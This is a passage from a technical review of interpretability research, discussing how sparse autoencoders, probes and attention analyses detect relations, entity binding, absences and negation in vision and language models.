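The CLS token contained a good deal of information about how colours and shapes were combined, but a linear probe could recover almost none of it beyond what the separate lists of colours and shapes provided. An SAE trained on CLS tokens would probably miss this information too, since each latent's activity depends on a linear projection of the token. The patches together contained nearly all of the information, but the experiment did not test whether the network uses it.

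### What the same-object signal consists of

A probe with 90% accuracy on "same object" may be detecting something slightly different. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, pointed out that two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can do well without linking distant ones. In large objects, the probability that a probe on DINOv3 assigned to "same object" fell from 0.74 for nearby patches to 0.50 for patches 22 to 32 patch widths apart. The decline roughly followed

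P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the level at which it stops falling. On another photograph collection, COCO, λ was about 5.5 patches.

According to Singal, the part that does not fade is linked to an object's class. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when distances were matched. Li and colleagues had similarly found that the middle layers of DINOv2 distinguished identical red cars in a picture, while the later layers increasingly merged them. The probe therefore detects a mixture of closeness, class and object identity.

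The choice of images can also make a relation seem absent. MAE did poorly on photographs in both studies, and in Singal's test it was close to chance. But in *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained pairwise probes on images of two identical blobs placed close together, and the probes reached 99.0% accuracy on a smaller MAE model. When they rotated or shuffled the patches to break up the blobs' outlines, accuracy fell to 87.3% or lower. MAE can evidently represent which patches belong together, at least when a continuous outline connects them.

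Some evidence suggests that networks use the same-object signal. Li and colleagues took the part of each activation that their probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. They then retrained simple classifiers to outline individual objects from the altered activations. The overlap with the correct outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they instead gave all patches of an object their correct average signal, the overlap rose to 37.0%. Shuffling also worsened DINOv2's training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. The shuffled part may have carried other information too, and Li and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the signal improves performance.

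### Adding relations to segments

Another approach keeps the segments and adds relations between them afterwards. Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, combined two existing programs. LIME blanks out random sets of superpixels to find the ones that matter most to a classifier's answer. Aleph learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. The combined method, LIME-Aleph, explains one image at a time:

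1. LIME selects the few most important superpixels.
2. The method records their colours and checks which of six relations hold between them: left of, right of, top of, bottom of, on and under.
3. For each relation that holds, it swaps the two superpixels and runs the classifier on the altered image. The image becomes a positive example if the classifier still gives the class a probability of at least 0.8, and a negative example otherwise.
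4. Aleph searches for a rule that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

One test of this used a small network that classified pictures of coloured squares on a grid. When the class was "a green square is left of a blue square", Aleph found exactly that rule from three positive and four negative examples. It did less well on towers, which had a blue square at the bottom and a green and a cyan square above it in either order. One of its rules required only that the cyan square be on top of another square, and another only that it be somewhere above a blue one. Both rules fit these towers, but they also fit arrangements that are not towers.

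Aleph can combine the six relations, for instance to express "between" as right of one square and left of another, but it cannot create new basic relations. Adding "same colour" to the list would not help, because swapping two squares changes their positions but not whether their colours match. If a classifier relied only on matching colours, every altered image would remain a positive example, and Aleph would have no negative examples to learn from.

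Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024), in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*, replaced the superpixels with concepts taken from the network's own filters. Their method, CoReX, can use a rule such as "the spout is right of the handle" to explain why a network classified a picture as a teapot and not a vase, though that rule holds only for teapots that face right. CoReX works out the relation from where the concepts appear in the image, so its rules can predict the network's answers without showing that any activation represents "right of".

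## Who lives where: how language models bind people to facts

Language models also have to represent relations. To answer "Where does Bob live?" after reading "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", a model must keep track of which city goes with which person. Researchers call this binding. A plain sum of concept vectors can't record this, just as it couldn't record whether the duck was on top of the capybara:

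Alice + Paris + Bob + London = Alice + London + Bob + Paris

Language models answer such questions easily, so they must represent the pairing in some other way. The form of that representation determines whether an SAE or a probe can find it.

### How a network could combine two vectors

Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed ways of combining two vectors, x and y, without losing track of which is which. The simplest is to multiply each by its own matrix before adding them:

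r = Ax + By

If x stands for Alice and y for Bob, r can represent "Alice admires Bob", and swapping x and y gives a different vector for "Bob admires Alice". If A and B are random matrices, the directions Avᵢ and Bvᵢ are nearly at right angles, so projecting r onto Avᵢ recovers the strength of concept i in x. Attention works similarly, since each head multiplies other tokens' vectors by a learned matrix and adds the result to the current token's vector.

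This formula distinguishes the roles within one fact, but it loses the pairings when several facts are added together. If a network added A·Alice + B·Paris to A·Bob + B·London, the total would again be the same as if Alice lived in London and Bob in Paris. To preserve the pairings, the network would have to hold the two facts in separate vectors or use different matrices for each.

If each activation is z = x + Ay, where x describes the current token and y the previous one, then every concept has two directions, v and Av, and a sparse autoencoder would probably learn a separate latent for each. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features, and suggest that because of them, a direction that detects a concept well could be poor for controlling the model. In their hypothetical example, a probe for toxic text is trained on prompts that all end in a harmless word. The probe could find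 Av, the trace of an earlier toxic word, while the model's next word depends more on v.

A second way to combine vectors is the outer product, a table of every number in x multiplied by every number in y:

r = xyᵀ

Multiplying this table by y recovers x, up to its length, because ry = xyᵀy = ‖y‖²x. A network could also add the outer products for Alice and Paris and for Bob and London without mixing up the pairs. But two vectors of 768 numbers produce a table of 589,824, which the network would have to compress. There are also up to m² pairs of concepts, each with its own direction, and many pairs would be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture", where each word may be common enough to get a latent but the combination may not be.

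A third way is a shared identifier, like the customer number that links two tables in a database. The network adds one tag to the vectors for Alice and Paris and another to those for Bob and London. Two tokens t₁ and t₂ then belong together if

A_id t₁ ≈ A_id t₂

where A_id is a matrix that extracts the tag. The tags need only differ from one another, so they could be effectively random in each new text, leaving an SAE with no recurring pattern to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that is present in a network but hidden from such tools "dark matter", and they proposed looking for it in small models trained to combine concepts.

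### A small model that looks up facts by address

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a longer write-up by one of the researchers, gives most of the details. The researchers trained a transformer with two layers, each containing only two attention heads, on 16 million artificial prompts. Each prompt listed five to eight facts, written as an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. It ended with a relation, an entity and a question mark, and the model had to supply the missing second entity. With ordinary words, a prompt might be "Alice lives-in Paris, Bob works-in Rome, … lives-in Alice?" The question reversed the order of entity and relation so that the model could not answer by continuing a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The trained model answered every test prompt correctly.

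The researchers first used linear probes to find out what layer 0, the first layer, writes at each comma. Before this layer, the comma's activation contained no information about the fact, and a probe for the second entity scored 1.13%, about chance for 100 possibilities. After it, probes identified the first entity and the relation from one head's output, and the second entity from the other head's output, all with 100% accuracy. The first head thus writes an address, such as "Alice, lives-in", and the second writes the content stored there, such as "Paris".

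The address could have been an arbitrary vector for each of the 1,000 entity–relation pairs. To check, the researchers averaged the first head's output for each pair and tried to approximate it as a sum:

address(entity, relation) ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation)

where μ is the same for all pairs. This sum explained 99.8% of the variation between pairs. The design of the model makes such a sum likely, however. A head in the first layer outputs a weighted mixture of transformed token vectors, so if the weights barely change, the entity and the relation each contribute a fixed part. Larger models have more layers and other components, so the result may not carry over to them.

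The second layer, layer 1, uses the address to find the right fact. An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can attend to. The larger the inner product of a query and a key, the more the head attends to the key's token. At the question mark in every test prompt, both heads in this layer scored the correct comma higher than any other, by an average margin of more than 100. They copied the content from that comma to the output.

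To confirm that the address controls the answer, the researchers copied an address that matched the question onto the comma of another fact. Two commas now matched, and the model's output became uncertain between their contents. When they also corrupted the original address, the model switched to the other fact's content. The correct answer's raw score went from 24.46 above the other answer's to 24.49 below it.

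The model therefore avoids the problem of the plain sum by storing each fact at its own comma. "Alice, lives-in" and "Paris" belong together because they are in the same vector. If an SAE had clean latents for entities, relations and contents, an auditor could read each fact from the latents active at its comma.

### What the sparse autoencoders found

The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the comma activations, using both the output of the address head and the full activation after layer 0. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the average number of active latents per input, here to eight. For each entity, relation, content or pair, they then found the latent with the best F1 score and averaged these scores.

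| Concept | Activation | Linear probe accuracy | Mean best F1 of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Address head | 100% | 0.585 |
| Relation | Address head | 100% | 0.778 |
| Content | After layer 0 | 100% | 0.958 |
| Entity–relation pair | After layer 0 | 100% | 0.195 |

Even an SAE that correctly separated the address into its parts might score no higher than 0.195 for pairs, so the low score isn't clear evidence of failure. If the address is a sum of two parts, the natural dictionary has one latent per entity and one per relation, but none for pairs. Suppose the 1,000 pairs combine 100 entities with 10 relations, all equally common. A perfect latent for Alice is active for all ten of her pairs. As a detector of "Alice, lives-in", it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, which gives an F1 of 0.18.

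The probe's perfect score for pairs is also unsurprising, because its score for "Alice, lives-in" can be the sum of its scores for Alice and "lives-in", and this sum is highest for the correct pair. The same additive address can therefore produce both a high probe score and a low F1 for pairs.

The scores for the parts are stronger evidence that the SAE missed something. The entity and the relation each have their own direction at the address head, which should suit an SAE, yet the average best F1 for entities was only 0.585. A latent that was never active for the wrong entity would get this score if it were active for only 41% of the right entity's appearances.

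An SAE latent could have represented either part, but the SAEs missed both. A latent could also detect a pair. Along a suitable direction, Alice contributes 1 and "lives-in" contributes 1, so only their combination reaches 2, and a latent with a threshold of 1.5 would detect it. The dictionary at the address head had enough latents for all 1,000 pairs. The dictionary after layer 0 would have been about 76 latents short if it also had to include one for each of the 100 contents, but that shortage is far too small to explain a score of 0.195.

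It is unclear why the SAE did not find the parts. One possibility is that the limit on active latents was too loose. Two would be enough to describe almost any address, but BatchTopK allowed eight on average and did not reward using fewer, so the SAE could divide an entity's appearances among several latents. Another possibility is absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) showed can happen even when every concept is linear and sparse. If the SAE learned a latent for "Alice, lives-in", its latent for Alice might not activate on that pair. Training SAEs with different limits on the number of active latents would help distinguish these explanations.

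When the researchers replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model still answered every question correctly, so the SAE had not lost the address altogether. It spread the information over several latents, none of which cleanly matched an entity or relation. The write-up calls this "not a full dark-matter result", which seems right, since probes and interventions found the address easily.

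### When order is a matter of strength

Another small transformer represents order in a way that none of the formulas above describes. *Order by Scale* reports an attention-only model that adds two vectors without multiplying them by different matrices, but gives them different weights:

r = αx + βy

The relative size of α and β shows which item comes first. For example, 0.7·Paris + 0.3·London could stand for "Paris, London", and 0.3·Paris + 0.7·London for "London, Paris". Paris has the same direction in both positions, so there are no echo features. But a method that records only which concepts are present can't distinguish the two orders.

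SAEs can capture this kind of order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on a model that copies ordered pairs. In one of them, the strength of a single latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98% of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. Scaling this single latent up or down swapped the order of the model's output in 49.8% of all cases, and in 77.8% of the cases where the latent was active.

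This shows that an SAE can make a relation available in a single latent, but it doesn't contradict the two-layer study, because the two models solve different tasks by different mechanisms, one using the strengths of vectors and the other their directions. The result also reveals a weakness of scores such as F1, which treat a latent as either on or off. A latent that is active for both orders, strongly for one and weakly for the other, would look useless, and an auditor who relied on such scores would overlook it.

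### Identifiers in large language models

There is good evidence that large language models use something like the shared identifiers that Wattenberg and Viégas describe. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters short texts saying, for example, that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. They proposed that the activations at the names and countries are sums:

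name in pair k: g(name) + c(k)
country in pair k: f(country) + b(k)

The vectors c(k) and b(k) are the tags that link a person to a country. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag is paired with his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags. They estimated the difference between the second and first tags by averaging over many texts, then added it to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. If the formula is right, the model should now link Alice to Thailand and Bob to France.

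| Tags swapped | Accuracy for first person | Accuracy for second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the right answers, as expected if only the match between them matters. Using random vectors instead of the tags had almost no effect. When the researchers changed the model's information about where the names and countries appeared in the text, its answers stayed nearly the same. The tags are therefore more than a record of token positions.

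They found such tags in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model, and tags from one task also worked in others. But they found that the model used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

These results make one of Wattenberg and Viégas's worries less pressing. If the tags were random in each text, averaging over many texts would have cancelled them out. Since the tag for the second pair is similar from text to text, an SAE could learn a latent for it. But the examples that activate this latent most would be the second items of all sorts of lists, so a person would probably label it "second item", which is accurate but doesn't reveal which country goes with Bob. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the tags on two tokens.

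With longer lists, models also rely on other signals. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In one of their examples, a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the second text and inserted it into the run on the first. The answer then depends on what that activation contains:

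- If it contains the position of the fact (second), the model answers "jam".
- If it contains the name in the question (Ann), the model answers "ale".
- If it contains a pointer to the answer itself (pie), the model answers "pie".

All three signals affected the models' answers. In lists of 20 facts, the positional signal dominated at the beginning and end, but in the middle it explained only about 20% of one Gemma model's answers. The signal was blurred there, so the model often picked a neighbouring fact, and the other two signals mattered more. A simple model combining all three predicted the language models' output probabilities with 95% agreement. An auditor who found only the positional signal would therefore have a good account of the models' answers for short lists but a poor one for the middle of long lists.

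### A grid of people and relations

A person usually has more than one attribute, so one tag per person is not enough. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) uses texts in which several people each have several attributes. In one, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Each city can be labeled with a number for the person followed by a number for the relation, both assigned in order of introduction. Phoenix is then (1, 1), Perm (1, 2), Austin (2, 1) and Berlin (2, 2).

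Dai and colleagues trained a regression to predict these two numbers from the activation at each city in Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Two to five directions in a middle layer were enough for a nearly perfect fit. When they plotted the activations along the two most important directions, the cities formed a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

They then moved a city's activation around this plane while the model answered questions. The city's score was highest in its own cell of the grid and fell smoothly as the activation moved away. Disturbing the activations within the plane made the model much less accurate, while disturbing them along random directions had little effect, so the model uses the grid to find the answer.

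The grid may be hard for an SAE to represent. In a grid of three people and three relations, other cells surround the middle one, as in Hindupur and colleagues' example of a surrounded cluster. The middle person also lies between the first and the third. A single ReLU or JumpReLU latent could not isolate the middle cell or the middle person using only the grid's two directions, though it might if the activations also differ along other directions. Dai and colleagues did not train SAEs, so we don't know whether one could isolate the cells.

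A supervised tool can read the grid well. In one test, a text said that a nurse lived in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, that the person in Singapore was male and that the person in Canada was female. The researchers used the activation at "female" to predict whom the word described. Over many such texts, they were right 95% of the time when the text fitted gender stereotypes and 94% when it went against them. The method required knowing in advance what to look for and having texts labelled with the correct numbers. A regression trained on one subject, such as cities, worked unevenly on others unless the researchers first shifted the activations. All their texts were synthetic, except in a limited test on real documents.

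### Relations that lie in a match

The two-layer model and the identifiers in large models both suggest that language models relate a question to its answer by matching a query at one position with a key at another. As with pairs of image patches, a latent that depends on only one of the two vectors cannot represent this match.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a way to find out what a head is matching. They take a query q, a key k⁺ that matches it in some property, and a key k⁻ that doesn't. Averaging over many examples gives

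ΔC = average of q(k⁺)ᵀ − average of q(k⁻)ᵀ

If everything else about the two keys is the same on average, only the effect of the chosen property remains. A standard matrix decomposition then finds the directions in the queries and keys that produce that effect.

The researchers applied this method to Llama 3.1-8B, using lists of nine objects in labelled boxes. Matching by an object's place in the list usually took two or three directions, and matching by the object itself took nine or ten. Changing either set of directions in the keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to another, and changing both moved most of it. The method finds relations that no single position contains, but, as with a probe, a researcher has to choose the property first.

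A stricter test of matching is to change the query and the keys together. If attention depends only on whether they match, changing either one alone should redirect it, but changing both should leave it where it was. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, ran this test on texts in which two boxes swap contents. They measured the change in the log ratio of attention to the wrong pair over attention to the right pair, so a positive number means attention shifted toward the wrong pair.

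| Tag changed | Gemma-9B | Gemma-12B | Llama-3B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.17 |
| In the query | 2.66 | 0.26 | −0.46 | 0.18 |
| In the keys | 2.08 | 0.29 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| In both | −0.12 | −0.04 | 1.69 | 0.98 |

Gemma-9B behaved as predicted. Changing the query multiplied the ratio by about 14, and changing the keys as well cancelled the effect. Gemma-12B showed the same pattern much more weakly. In the two Llama models, changing the keys had most of the effect and changing both did not cancel it, so a simple match between tags doesn't explain how they retrieve a fact.

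Oh and Demberg also found that after a text says two boxes swap contents, the models keep the original pairs and mostly work out the effect of the swap when asked about a box. Suppose box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and the boxes then swap contents. An auditor who searched the activations straight after the swap for "box R contains the sock" might find nothing, even though the model would answer correctly a moment later.

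SAEs can still help to find a match if researchers look at pairs of latents. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote a head's attention score as a sum over all such pairs, leaving out the terms for offsets and reconstruction errors:

score = sum over i and j of aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the strength of latent i at the query's position, bⱼ is the strength of latent j at the key's position, and W is the head's learned matrix. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents to the score.

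They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it judged whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Some heads scored higher when "yellow" at one position was paired with "banana" at the other, and lower when "red" was. Other heads did the reverse. Strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The heads' output then activated a latent for plausible properties of things, or one for statements that do not fit together. An ordinary search of the dictionary could find these latents, which represent the result of the comparison, but the comparison itself is visible only in the pairs.

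Kamath and colleagues listed entity binding among the cases they still wanted to study. How well their method works on it will depend on the dictionary. In the two-layer model, the SAE had no clean latents for the entities in an address, so the score for a single match would probably be spread over many pairs of latents that are hard to interpret.

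## Absent snouts and the word "not": concepts defined by what is missing

An image classifier may favour one breed of dog because a picture lacks the snout of another. Segment clustering can't return a concept defined by an absence. SAEs and probes can sometimes find absences and negations, but what they find is easy to mistake for something else.

### A neuron that responds to a missing snout

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define an encoded absence by what happens when a concept is added to an input. A neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of that input, if

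activation with the concept < activation without the concept

The same definition works for a direction in activation space, with the projection onto the direction in place of the neuron's activation.

A network needs two things to build such a neuron. One is a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept. The other is a source of positive activity, so that the new neuron is active when the concept is missing. Suppose a neuron helps to tell Irish setters from Sussex spaniels, which also have reddish coats. Its activation could be

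z = max(0, r − 2s)

where r is the strength of "reddish coat" and s is the strength of "spaniel snout".

| Picture | r | s | r − 2s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sussex spaniel | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Grey car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here the positive activity comes from the coat, but a constant offset would also work.

People usually interpret a neuron by looking at the pictures that activate it most. For this neuron, those pictures all show reddish coats and no spaniel snouts. A viewer would notice the coats but could not tell that the missing snouts matter, because the pictures also lack bridges, teapots and many other things. The spaniel and the car both have a final activation of 0, so someone who records only z cannot distinguish a suppressed neuron from one that received no input.

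Attribution methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that raised or lowered an output, have a similar problem. A picture of a setter contains no spaniel snout to highlight. Hesse and colleagues propose two remedies:

- Compute the attribution for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes. A spaniel's snout should then show up as negative evidence.
- Search for the inputs that make the neuron's value as low as possible, before the network replaces negative values with zero.

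They first tried both methods on a small network they built by hand from a model of motion detection in fruit flies. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, with weights of 1 and −1. The other averages the two. For the first output, standard attribution and the image patch that activated it most showed only rightward motion. Attribution on the other class marked leftward motion as negative, and the patch that activated the output least showed leftward motion. For the second output, the lowest activation was zero, which correctly indicated that this output encodes no absence.

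Training can produce the same arrangement. Another small network learned to tell whether an image contained a green pixel. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a detector of red and blue and a negative weight from a detector of green. Adding a green pixel to images that had none lowered the output's average activation from 0.22 to −0.11.

### Absences in ImageNet classifiers

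Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in larger networks by examining the last layer of three ImageNet classifiers. For each channel (unit) in the layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. They chose the patch at random, or from the image patches that activated the channel most or least.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
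|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The least activating patches cut the average activation by about two thirds in VGG19 and five sixths in ResNet-50, while random patches had little effect. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The difference from random patches was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16.

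These counts probably overstate how many channels have learned to use an absence, because the definition is easy to satisfy. Adding one concept can slightly lower another concept's projection through ordinary interference between their directions, and this would count as an encoded absence. A search through every patch of a large image collection will also usually find something that lowers a channel's activation. The size of the drop and its effect on the network's answer are better evidence that a channel uses an absence.

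To measure the effect on ResNet-50's answers, the researchers took each image the network classified correctly, found the most important channel, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's borders. This changed the answer in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. However, the patches could also have added evidence for another class. When the researchers let the patches lower activations but not raise them, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression therefore affects some answers but explains only a small part of the 84%.

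Channels important for one class were often suppressed by features of similar classes. For example, patches showing Leonbergers, a large dog breed, suppressed a channel important for recognising border collies. For each channel they displayed, the researchers selected three of the eight patches that activated it least, and the full sets were more mixed.

A description of a neuron can also include "not" before a concept that doesn't suppress the neuron. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas describes neurons with logical formulas, using "not" when a neuron's active regions do not overlap with a concept. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of those concepts, the average activation in VGG19 was 2.51, almost the same as the 2.53 for random patches on the same channels.

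### A shortcut that depends on absence

A network that seems to have been repaired can still be flawed if an encoded absence was overlooked. In ISIC, a collection of skin photographs, pictures of benign lesions often include colourful patches, so a network may learn to use the patches instead of the lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this problem by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one.

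A common correction adds a penalty during training whenever the patch contributes to the "benign" output. Another version also penalises the patch's contribution to the "malignant" output, including negative contributions. The table shows the average accuracy on benign and malignant lesions with each version.

| Correction | Patches on benign lesions | Patches on malignant lesions | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
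| None | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| "Benign" output only | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Both outputs | 89% | 59% | 81% |

With the common correction, the network recognised only 17% of malignant lesions that had a patch beside them. It relied less on the patch as evidence for "benign", but still used it as evidence against "malignant". Penalising both outputs raised the figure to 43%.

The correction seems to have weakened the shortcut without eliminating it, since the corrected network still missed more than half of the malignant lesions with a patch. Hesse and colleagues concluded that their correction had removed the bias because a network trained without the artificial patches also scored 81% on images without patches, but that comparison includes no images with patches.

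### Latents that are active everywhere except on the object

These experiments looked at individual channels and outputs, but an SAE can also learn a latent that depends on an object but is inactive on it. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on DINOv2. Their version of DINOv2 has 261 activations per image: 256 for patches, one for the CLS token, and four for registers, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch. The SAE used an average of eight latents per activation and explained more than 88% of the variation in the activations.

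Fel and colleagues then measured how much each latent contributed to a linear classifier that recognises ImageNet classes from DINOv2's activations. They multiplied the latent's average strength by the inner product of its direction and the classifier's direction for the class. For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important latents was active across much of the picture but not on the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" latents.

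The usual display would make such a latent look like a detector of grass or sky. To find out what it depends on, the researchers covered random parts of a picture, ran the altered picture through DINOv2 and the SAE, and recorded the latent's activity, repeating this 8,000 times for each explanation. The animal was the most important region, although the latent was inactive there, and the latent stopped responding when the animal was removed. A better label would be "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here".

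Attention makes this possible by copying information about the rabbit to the background patches. This copying may also help with classification, because the classifier uses the average of the patch activations along with the CLS token. Evidence on background patches therefore affects the result, and some of it may remain when part of the animal is hidden.

This result shows that a dictionary can contain a concept that involves an absence, but only a local one. Adding a rabbit to a picture makes the latent more active on the other patches, whereas a latent for "there is no rabbit in this picture" would have to become less active.

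The hole over the animal might also come from the SAE rather than DINOv2. Suppose DINOv2 adds a direction for "rabbit in this picture" to every patch. On the rabbit itself, more specific latents, such as one for fur, could absorb that direction, leaving the general latent active only on the background. The masking test does not rule this out, since the general latent would still depend on the rabbit. If projecting the original activations onto the latent's direction gave high values on the rabbit too, absorption would be the more likely explanation.

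The same dictionary contains latents for properties of the whole image. Fel and colleagues measured how each latent's activity was distributed across the 261 positions in 1.4 million images. Hundreds of latents were active only on registers, and those the researchers inspected responded to properties such as motion blur, lighting, lens distortion and artistic style. A heat map cannot help identify these latents, because registers have no location in the picture. Blur would also be hard to find with ACE, because the method enlarges small segments, which blurs them even when the photograph is sharp.

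### Opposites and signed codes

Whether an SAE learns a latent for an absence depends partly on how common the concept is. Suppose a direction v has a strength of 1 in 90% of activations and 0 in the rest. The SAE can represent this in two ways:

- It can use a latent with direction v, which is active 90% of the time.
- It can include v in the constant offset c and use a latent with direction −v, which is active only in the 10% of cases where the concept is missing.

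Both reconstruct the activations equally well, but the second's sparsity penalty is a ninth of the first's. If the concept occurs in only 1% of activations, the first has a far lower penalty, and the SAE represents the absence by leaving the latent at zero. An auditor should therefore not expect a latent for the absence of something rare, unless the network has a separate direction for that absence.

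Opposites are different from absences, and a standard SAE gives each opposite its own latent. Fel and colleagues found such pairs in the DINOv2 dictionary, including white and black shirts, and vertical and horizontal lines. A search for related latents by cosine similarity could miss these pairs, since their two directions have a similarity close to −1.

In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) proposed an SAE that allows negative strengths. It keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, along with their signs. If the encoder produces 3, −5, 1 and −0.5, and k is 2, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −5. In one of their examples, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

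Zhu and colleagues compared the designs on four language models. AbsTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity. It also worked better when they used latents to make models refuse harmful requests. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK raised the safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 79.1 for JumpReLU and 78.2 for TopK, and preserved slightly more of the model's general ability.

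However, the two sides of a signed latent are seldom opposites that a person can name. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) introduced another signed SAE, in which a latent is zero within a learned range and positive or negative outside it. With 16,384 latents, it rebuilt activations about as well as a non-negative SAE with 32,768. But judges who compared the two sides of a latent without knowing which SAE it came from rarely found an opposition they could name. The same was true of the other SAEs tested, including pairs of non-negative latents that pointed in nearly opposite directions. One of the more striking signed latents had the organisation Parent Revolution on one side and media owned by Rupert Murdoch on the other.

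Signed latents can be useful for interventions. Wieciech and colleagues found that positive and negative strengths of one latent moved the model's behaviour in opposite directions, whereas pairs of "opposite" non-negative latents did not. But a signed latent may simply store two unrelated concepts, so someone reading the dictionary shouldn't label its negative side "not X" without a test.

### How language models process "not"

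In text, the word "not" makes a negation visible, but the model still has to combine it with the phrase that follows. Adding a fixed "not" vector to the vector for "gas" does not by itself produce an answer such as "solid". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, compared two ways in which a model might complete a sentence of the form "X that is not Y is …":

- *Construction*: the model builds a representation of "not Y", which then promotes suitable answers. For "not gas", it might promote "solid" and "liquid".
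- *Suppression*: the model promotes words related to X and lowers the scores of those that fit Y.

They wrote 162 questions in four formats each, giving 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation such as "not" or "cannot". For every prompt, they checked whether the model scored the right answer higher than the answer to the other prompt in the pair.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
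|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without negation | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy with negation | 50.5% | 45.2% |
| Pairs in which negation shifts the scores the right way | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| Accuracy with negation and late attention blocked | 67.8% | 65.9% |

Both models often made mistakes such as completing "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". Adding the negation almost always shifted the scores in the right direction, but not far enough. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the final token from attending to most earlier tokens in the later layers, accuracy rose by 17 to 21 percentage points (last row), so attention in those layers had been promoting words associated with the phrase, whether or not it was negated. They reported the result for the best starting layer, which probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new questions.

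The model starts processing the negation much earlier. Attention copies information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase, and by layer 4 a classifier using a single direction could tell negated phrases from ordinary ones almost perfectly. An SAE could therefore learn a latent for "negated". An auditor would have to read that latent together with the one for the phrase, since a "gas" latent might be active in both "gas" and "not gas".

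Middle layers then pass the result to the final token. In Llama, blocking attention around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. To see what this attention contributed, Zhou and colleagues converted its output directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The output raised the score of "solid" for prompts containing "not gas", and of "America" for prompts containing "not in Asia". When the negated concept was Europe, it lowered the scores of words such as "Europeans".

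Another language model judged whether the ten most promoted words at each of nine layers were related to "not Y", and found at least one that was in more than 80% of the examples. Using the same procedure, it found words related to Y among the most suppressed words in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. But the comparison may favour construction, because "not in Asia" covers many more words than "in Asia" and so is easier to match by chance.

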